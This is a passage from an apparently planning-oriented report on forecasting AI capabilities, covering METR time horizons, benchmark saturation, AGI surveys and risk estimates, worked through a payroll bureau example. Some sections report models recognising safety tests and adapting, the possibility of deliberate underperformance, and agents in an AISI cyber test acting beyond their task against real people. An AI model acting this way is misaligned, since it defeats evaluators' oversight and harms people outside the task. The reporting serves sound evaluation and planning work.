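A working month of 167 hours is a reasonable choice for H1. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider once AI can complete multiweek software projects alone. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes 2.06 doublings, or 7.4 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Counting from METR's November update, that gives July 2027. (The trend is based on models' release dates, so counting from the model's release would give a slightly earlier date.) The table shows how the date changes with the doubling time and the required success rate.

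| Doubling time | 50% success, H0 = 40 hours | 80% success, H0 = 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7.4 months (July 2027) | 15.8 months (March 2028) |
| 130.8 days (4.30 months) | 8.9 months (August 2027) | 18.8 months (June 2028) |
| 196.5 days (6.46 months) | 13.3 months (December 2027) | 28.3 months (March 2029) |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, which delays the date by 8 to 15 months. That is more than the difference between the fastest and slowest doubling times in the 50% column. Before debating the trend, an organisation should therefore decide how reliable the AI would have to be.

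The forecast also depends on whose month of work the organisation has in mind. METR's human testers are new to each task, like freelance contractors. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A month of work by an experienced employee might therefore correspond to 5 to 18 months on METR's scale, which would add another 8 to 15 months to the forecast at the current pace of progress.

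The formula has tended to give dates that are too late. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, well after July 2027, the date current figures imply. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar calculation that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, did in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and by November the best models had reached roughly 40. D had shrunk while people were still using the old value. An organisation should recalculate at each METR update, and use the shortest credible D for any preparation that must not be late.

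### Where the measurement breaks down

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and in early 2026 it was running out of the harder ones. By February, METR (2026) considered even the enlarged set nearly saturated. Only 5 of its 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66. At today's pace, models would take 13 months to progress from the lower end of that interval to the upper. Results had also become sensitive to the statistical methods. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

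In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The November update uses a new set with much longer tasks, so the 40-hour estimate is not simply an out-of-range result from the old set. But Kinniment and colleagues say in their full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Doubling an AI system's time horizon is a bigger advance at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond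 30 minutes, the relationship between human time and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, so this problem affects the history of the trend more than an extrapolation from 40 hours.

Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans matters more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would shift the July 2027 estimate by about four months either way. Kwa and colleagues likewise trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

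All of these results concern tasks with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they were improving just as fast on them. Still, performance drops substantially when METR judges the whole result instead of using an automatic score. The November update adds work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

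### Rankings and real work

Composite indices cover more ground by combining many tests into one number. Two widely used ones are the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on the Intelligence Index. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, the company gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 and Muse Ember 36, with Ember costing about a fiftieth as much per task.

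An index helps adopters choose between suppliers and see how quickly a given level of ability is getting cheaper. But a score of 65 does not mean a model can do 65% of a job, and a rise from 36 to 44 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 57 to 65. The publisher also sometimes changes the component tests, so planners should compare scores only within one version.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own operations and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's own index. Epoch is one small research organisation with its own idea of good work, so other employers might get different results. But the test shows that the top-ranked model can still fall short of what an employer needs.

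The bureau can run a similar trial. It could give the agent the original files from 40 finished jobs that have time sheets, then ask a clerk to mark the results alongside the human versions without knowing which is which. If 30 of the agent's 40 results are acceptable, its true success rate is probably between 60% and 86%. That range is too wide to decide whether to let the agent work unsupervised, but it is better evidence about payroll than any public score. The bureau can also sort the jobs by length to see whether success falls on longer ones, as it does on METR's tasks.

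### How fast a test wears out

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model scored 8%. By November 2026, 22 months later, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, as Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

That rise overstates the gain in ability. The test excluded questions that the best models of the time could answer, so early scores were low by design. Kwa and colleagues argue that choosing questions this way biases comparisons with people. The use of tools also makes the later score less comparable. HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, hasn't delayed high scores for long. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October, according to Artificial Analysis in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index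 v5*.

Tests can also lose value through contamination, when their questions or answers get into the training data. A high score may then reflect memory. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, had been contaminated, as Epoch AI (2026) recounts in *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI also found that many of the automatic checks it examined rejected correct solutions, so a low score may reflect bad marking.

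RAND's researchers observe that leading tests often saturate within two years. They recommend tests with new questions every month, tests that a program generates afresh for each run, and private question sets. An adopter can easily follow the last suggestion by keeping its trial jobs off the internet and out of any service that may use them for training. It should also choose jobs that today's models fail. If the agent already passes 39 of the 40, the trial will not show the next model's improvement.

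### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

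The 96% measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it changed its behaviour as a result. Still, it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Tests of ability are less affected. A model can't pretend to solve a problem that is beyond it, so a high score is still informative if the test is sound. But a model could deliberately do badly, so a low score on a dangerous ability is less reassuring.

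This matters for the 500 forged emails the payroll bureau planned to send its agent. If they arrive in one batch, with invented company names and no other work, they will look like a test. The bureau would do better to mix them into copies of ordinary correspondence over several weeks, with a realistic imitation of the bank's system, and to keep checking a sample of the agent's real decisions afterwards. OpenAI similarly supplements its tests by monitoring models during training and internal use.

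### AI that does AI research

If AI speeds up the work of building AI, the doubling time will shrink, and any date projected from the old doubling time will be too late. If it halved from 3.6 months to 1.8, the one-month horizon would move forward from July 2027 to March 2027.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors.) AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck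 that would stop the pace from rising further.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding still matters for Anthropic's own policy, which includes a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic would meet this threshold if progress were twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI could plausibly account for the difference. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has.

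Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute and that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

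The 88% doesn't limit the speed-up, because a team whose members steer every change could still make twice as many changes if each took half as long. But twice as many changes need not mean twice the progress, because experiments also need computing time and good ideas. The rate at which capabilities improve is a better indicator. METR's estimate of that rate at Anthropic has a wide interval, but it is reason enough for an organisation to also run its calculations with a shorter doubling time.

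### RAND's five indicators, brought up to date

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues proposed monitoring five areas together because any single measure can mislead. They meant the list to structure regular reassessment and did not tie any area to an automatic response. Three of their status entries need at least partial revision.

The first is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. RAND judged the best models to be well below experts on new kinds of problem, including those in FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). Even without the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew, these results go far beyond the ability RAND described.

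The entry on sensitive capabilities, such as cyberattack, is also dated. RAND wrote that models knew a lot but had limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a few runs of an AISI cyber test, agents with internet access went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. This evidence concerns only cybersecurity and does not change RAND's judgement on biology.

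Economic effects have changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. For investment in computing, RAND gave the cost of a single large training run. More recent figures cover the broader capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports plans that add up to about $740 billion for 2026. Tom's Hardware put the 2025 figure at about $410 billion.

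| Area | RAND's status, early 2026 | Late 2026 | Overtaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Expert level on some tests, well below it on newer ones | AI solves open research problems in mathematics | Yes |
| Automation of AI research | Large help with programming; people direct the research | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI; people still steer most code changes at Google DeepMind | Partly |
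| Economic utility | Some workers more productive; nothing visible in national statistics | No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees; few signs of wider effects on profit | Mostly not |
| Computing investment | Large training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Capital spending at four large companies up by about 80% in a year | Unclear, as the figures measure different things |
| Sensitive capabilities | Broad knowledge, limited ability to act alone | Agents sustain unrequested action against real people in a cyber test | Yes, for cybersecurity |

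The abilities have advanced much faster than the measured economic effects, so it matters which rows an organisation watches. A bank's security team should follow the last row, while its personnel department can give more weight to the third.

The OpenAI manuscripts also show a weakness common to all public indicators. METR's time-horizon page covers only publicly available models, and METR says the page does not include all of those. Developers have stronger systems in-house, so an adopter should treat the public figures as a minimum for what exists.

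### How far behind the open models are

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and a downloadable model matching it. Security planners can use it to estimate how long a new dangerous ability stays under a developer's control. A company that offers a model only through its own service can watch for misuse, refuse customers and withdraw the model. It loses those powers when it publishes the weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy and remove its safeguards.

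| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber ability through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability of the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General test scores of the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The last two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. They differ partly because they measure different abilities, so the bureau should use a cyber figure for cyber threats. To judge the size of the gap from a lag in months, the planner also needs to know how fast the best models are improving. A model six months behind has a horizon about half as long as the best models' if horizons double every 6.46 months, but less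 than a third as long if they double every 3.6 months.

A planner can add the lag to the formula's result. If closed models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in July 2027, and open models follow three to seven months later, people outside any developer's control will gain access to the same ability between October 2027 and early 2028.

The planner then compares the lag with each defence's lead time, which is the time from deciding on the defence to having it working. Suppose the payroll bureau needs nine months to replace its payment approval system. If it waits until a closed model has been shown to break into such systems, and open models follow four to seven months later, the new system will be ready two to five months too late. To be ready in time, the bureau would have to start before any public test had shown the ability. It could instead prepare a stopgap that takes less than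 four months, such as restoring manual approval for large payments.

The same lag also helps the bureau with the risk of losing its supplier. An open model that is a few months behind could take over routine queries if the supplier withdrew its service or raised its prices. The bureau would need to have tested that model on its own 40 jobs beforehand and have somewhere to run it.

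## Expert surveys and forecasts of when AGI will arrive

The trend in time horizons gives a date for AI that can do a month of software work, but not for AGI. Forecasting AGI also requires judging what else AI must be able to do and when it will be able to do it. Researchers have collected such judgements from AI scientists, practised forecasters and government officials. The central dates range from 2027 to 2116, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the question was worded and when the survey was done.

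### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (published in 2025), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They described human-level AI in two ways:

- High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. 1,714 people answered this question.
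- Full automation of labour: for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. 774 people answered.

Both questions concerned what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Both set a stricter standard than the definition of AGI given at the start, which requires only the ability to do most economically valuable work. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had used the same two descriptions.

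| Survey | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Before estimating when all occupations would be automatable, respondents had to do the same for four specific occupations, including surgeon and lorry driver, and think of one that would be among the last. This may have focused them on the hardest cases. Also, respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks.

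A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and they put machines that can do every task 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The published forecast of 2047 combines both sets of answers. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement.

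There is some reason to prefer the earlier date. Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it. Projecting that progress forward gave a median of 19 years to reach human level, much closer to the answer about tasks (24 years) than to the one about occupations (93 years).

For an organisation with a five-year plan, the probability of early arrival is more useful than the median date. The respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027, and a 10% chance of machines doing every occupation by 2037.

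A newer survey in the same series, from December 2024, covered more than 1,000 researchers. The median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

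### Forecasting platforms and a standing panel

Forecasting platforms let members of the public enter probabilities and revise them at any time. Grace and colleagues record that between 2023 and 2025, the median date for AGI on Metaculus, one of the largest platforms, moved from 2039 to 2031. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet money on outcomes, had central estimates in the 2030s.

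In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel about AGI. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

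The headline result is a median of 2050, but that date is conditional. The panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. They then gave a date on the assumption that this happens, with a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the two gives a rough overall probability:

chance by 2039 = 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

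chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

chance by 2065 = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

The panel's shorter-range forecasts underestimated progress. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts expected eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. By the previous section's rough conversion, the best models had reached about eight hours by November 2026. The panel gave its AGI dates before most of this year's progress, and it may well give earlier ones next time. This progress doesn't show that 2050 is too late, though, since outperforming professionals in every office occupation is much harder than finishing software tasks.

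### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group has since revised its dates, both later and earlier.

In late 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts later after building a new model. The change came mainly from a different assumption, that AI would speed up research less before AI could fully automate coding, rather than from a new measurement. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would happen between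 late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, further data had raised the figure to about 75%.

The dates then began to move earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but added two kinds of evidence: AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. They wanted alternatives to time horizons because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

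The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would more than satisfy most definitions of AGI.

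The group's main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's central estimate was that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

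The group combined this evidence with several ways of projecting forward:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
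| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

These dates are close together, but at least three of the four methods use data from Anthropic or from METR's study of it, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. METR's figure also depends on how it rates the difficulty of test questions. 凤凰网 reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions, and at 1.1 there would be almost no increase to attribute to AI. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

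Still, the November forecast uses recent evidence from inside a leading developer, which the large surveys lack. Planners should treat 2027 as a serious possibility, but they have less reason to treat it as the most reliable date.

### Forecasts of harm

A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't measure how much damage it would do. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study with lower estimates, in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%.

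Estimates of smaller and nearer harms are more useful to an ordinary organisation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that one happens by 2050 and a 25% chance that, if one happens at all, it happens by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that victims will report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. They expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The payroll bureau could use those two figures to test its fraud budget.

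The panel also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count under the question's rules because Anthropic had already released the models. A foreign customer would still have lost its supplier, so an adopter should read a forecast's rules before using the forecast to measure its own risk.

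### Eighteen risks with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of harms. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over three anonymous rounds, following the Delphi technique. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

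If organisations and governments simply continue as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The five risks with the highest average severity were false information and these four:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
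| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the rows means little. The intervals show only how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, which could still be far from the truth.

The 18 risks overlap, so combining them as if they were independent would be a mistake. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both of the first two rows. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18).

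The Delphi estimate for even one kind of risk is hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The institute's experts gave about 16% by 2031 for an event that might kill only 50 people, while the Delphi experts gave more than 20% to a catastrophe from a single kind of risk by late 2030. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. The Delphi scale allows harm to build up across many events and includes intangible damage. It also treats $100 billion in damage and a million deaths as equally catastrophic, or $100,000 per death. An economy the size of America's could lose that $100 billion to AI-assisted fraud within a few years. In addition, Saeri and colleagues report means for the Delphi study, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reports medians. In Grace and colleagues' survey, answers to one question about extremely bad outcomes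 had a mean of 9% and a median of 5%.

Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% threshold. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis. The results are most useful for checking which risks an organisation has left out, and are too uncertain for calculating expected losses in pounds.

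### What US security officials expect

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people who work or have worked on US national security. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, says that they included former under secretaries, retired generals and current government staff. Nearly half serve or have served in the Defense Department, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance...*

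*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that most survey respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. More than half thought the risk of catastrophe from loss of control was at or above the level they personally considered acceptable. Respondents disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered. This disagreement is a problem for any plan that relies on a visible warning.

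The institute wanted senior people whom researchers seldom reach, and 93% of its respondents had worked on AI policy. The results therefore describe officials who already deal with AI, and colleagues who don't might be less concerned or might never have thought about it. A larger sample doesn't correct for who gets invited or who agrees to answer, although the report's foreword says that the institute chose the sample size to avoid bias. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, funded the survey and was a partner in it. The survey is good evidence that some experienced officials are concerned about loss of control, but it adds little to the evidence on how likely that is, since respondents had no special way to measure it.

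### How good is the record?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but AGI can arrive only once. The nearest substitute is to check short-range forecasts about AI that people made in 2025 and 2026. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and took part in the institute's panel, compared several of these with what happened.

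| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
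| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

All five forecasts were too low. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. An organisation could reasonably move a panel's dates for new capabilities earlier but keep its dates for economic change.

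Most of these five errors probably share one cause, the faster progress after 2024, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. If progress slowed, the same forecasters could start predicting advances too early, as people have before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More recently, researchers surveyed in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of 18 specific tasks than those surveyed in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

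Sarma and colleagues compared surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and they consider the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal. They have much less confidence in any particular date, because a change of framing can move it by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They describe the methods as independent, but this may be an overstatement, because the people who answer surveys, trade in prediction markets and build models all watch the same product launches, and many read each other's forecasts.

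### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues say that influential forecasting models increasingly shape expectations and investment. If investors believe a forecast of AGI by 2030 and pay for more data centres, developers can train larger models and may reach AGI sooner. Sarma and colleagues also count investment among the more informative signals, because investors risk their own money. But a planner who treats that investment as separate confirmation of a forecast counts the same evidence twice if the investors were acting on the forecast.

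Forecasts can also delay what they predict. Lifland and colleagues published theirs partly to argue for a pause, but it assumes no substantial slowdown. If they persuaded developers or governments to stop, 2027 would pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody could tell from that alone whether the forecast had been sound. Support for slowing down may be growing. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress, although the two surveys may not have asked comparable questions.

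### Pooling three forecasts for a five-year plan

Suppose the payroll bureau is writing a plan that runs to the end of 2031. It wants to know the chance that AI that can do nearly all office work will exist by then. None of the three forecasts it chose gives a figure for that year, so it has to estimate one from each.

| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2031 | How the bureau estimates it |
|---|---|---|
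| Grace and colleagues, every task | 18% | Straight line from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 8% | Straight line from zero in 2026 to 20% in 2039 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 80% | The bureau's guess, because their 35–65% covers only the period before 2028 |

The simplest way to pool them is a weighted average, in which the weights add up to 1:

pooled chance = w1 × 18% + w2 × 8% + w3 × 80%

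The bureau has no objective way to set the weights. The Grace survey is large but three years old. The institute's panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used the newest evidence, but much of it came from one company. The bureau therefore tries four sets of weights and compares the pooled chance from each with the break-even chances of three preparations. A preparation's break-even chance is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent, and the preparation is worth funding if the pooled chance is higher.

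| Preparation | Cost | Loss prevented if the AI arrives | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain clerks to check AI's work | £30,000 | £400,000 | 7.5% |
| Launch an advisory service for clients | £150,000 | £500,000 | 30% |
| Sell the payroll business now | £900,000 | £1.2 million | 75% |

| Weights (Grace / institute / Lifland) | Pooled chance | Retrain? | Launch? | Sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
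| 50 / 50 / 0 | 13% | Yes | No | No |
| 45 / 45 / 10 | 20% | Yes | No | No |
| Equal | 35% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15 / 15 / 70 | 60% | Yes | Yes | No |

The pooled chance more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom, but only the decision about the advisory service changes. The managers can approve the retraining and reject the sale without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

The case for the advisory service is fragile even if they agree on equal weights. If the bureau had guessed 60% instead of 80% for the third forecast, the pooled chance would be 29%, just below the 30% needed to break even. It would also fall just below that if the bureau pooled the forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), another common method. Arguing more about the weights won't settle a choice this close. The bureau could instead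 spend £15,000 offering the service to a few clients, then decide whether to spend the other £135,000 once it has seen the demand and the next round of forecasts.

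## Scenarios, exercises and planning without a forecast

The payroll bureau could approve the retraining and reject the sale because each decision was the same under every set of weights it tried. Some planners look for decisions like these from the start. They describe several futures, test each plan against all of them, see where it fails, and repair or replace it. They don't have to agree first on which future is most likely. This approach is called robust decision making, and American defence planners, bank supervisors and Dutch flood engineers use methods like it.

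Ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for the top ones can go wrong, as British pandemic planning shows. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that influenza headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. When COVID-19 came, people without symptoms spread the virus, which the preparations had not allowed for. The UK's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead, which would exclude much of what people fear from AGI.

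### Building scenarios from uncertainties

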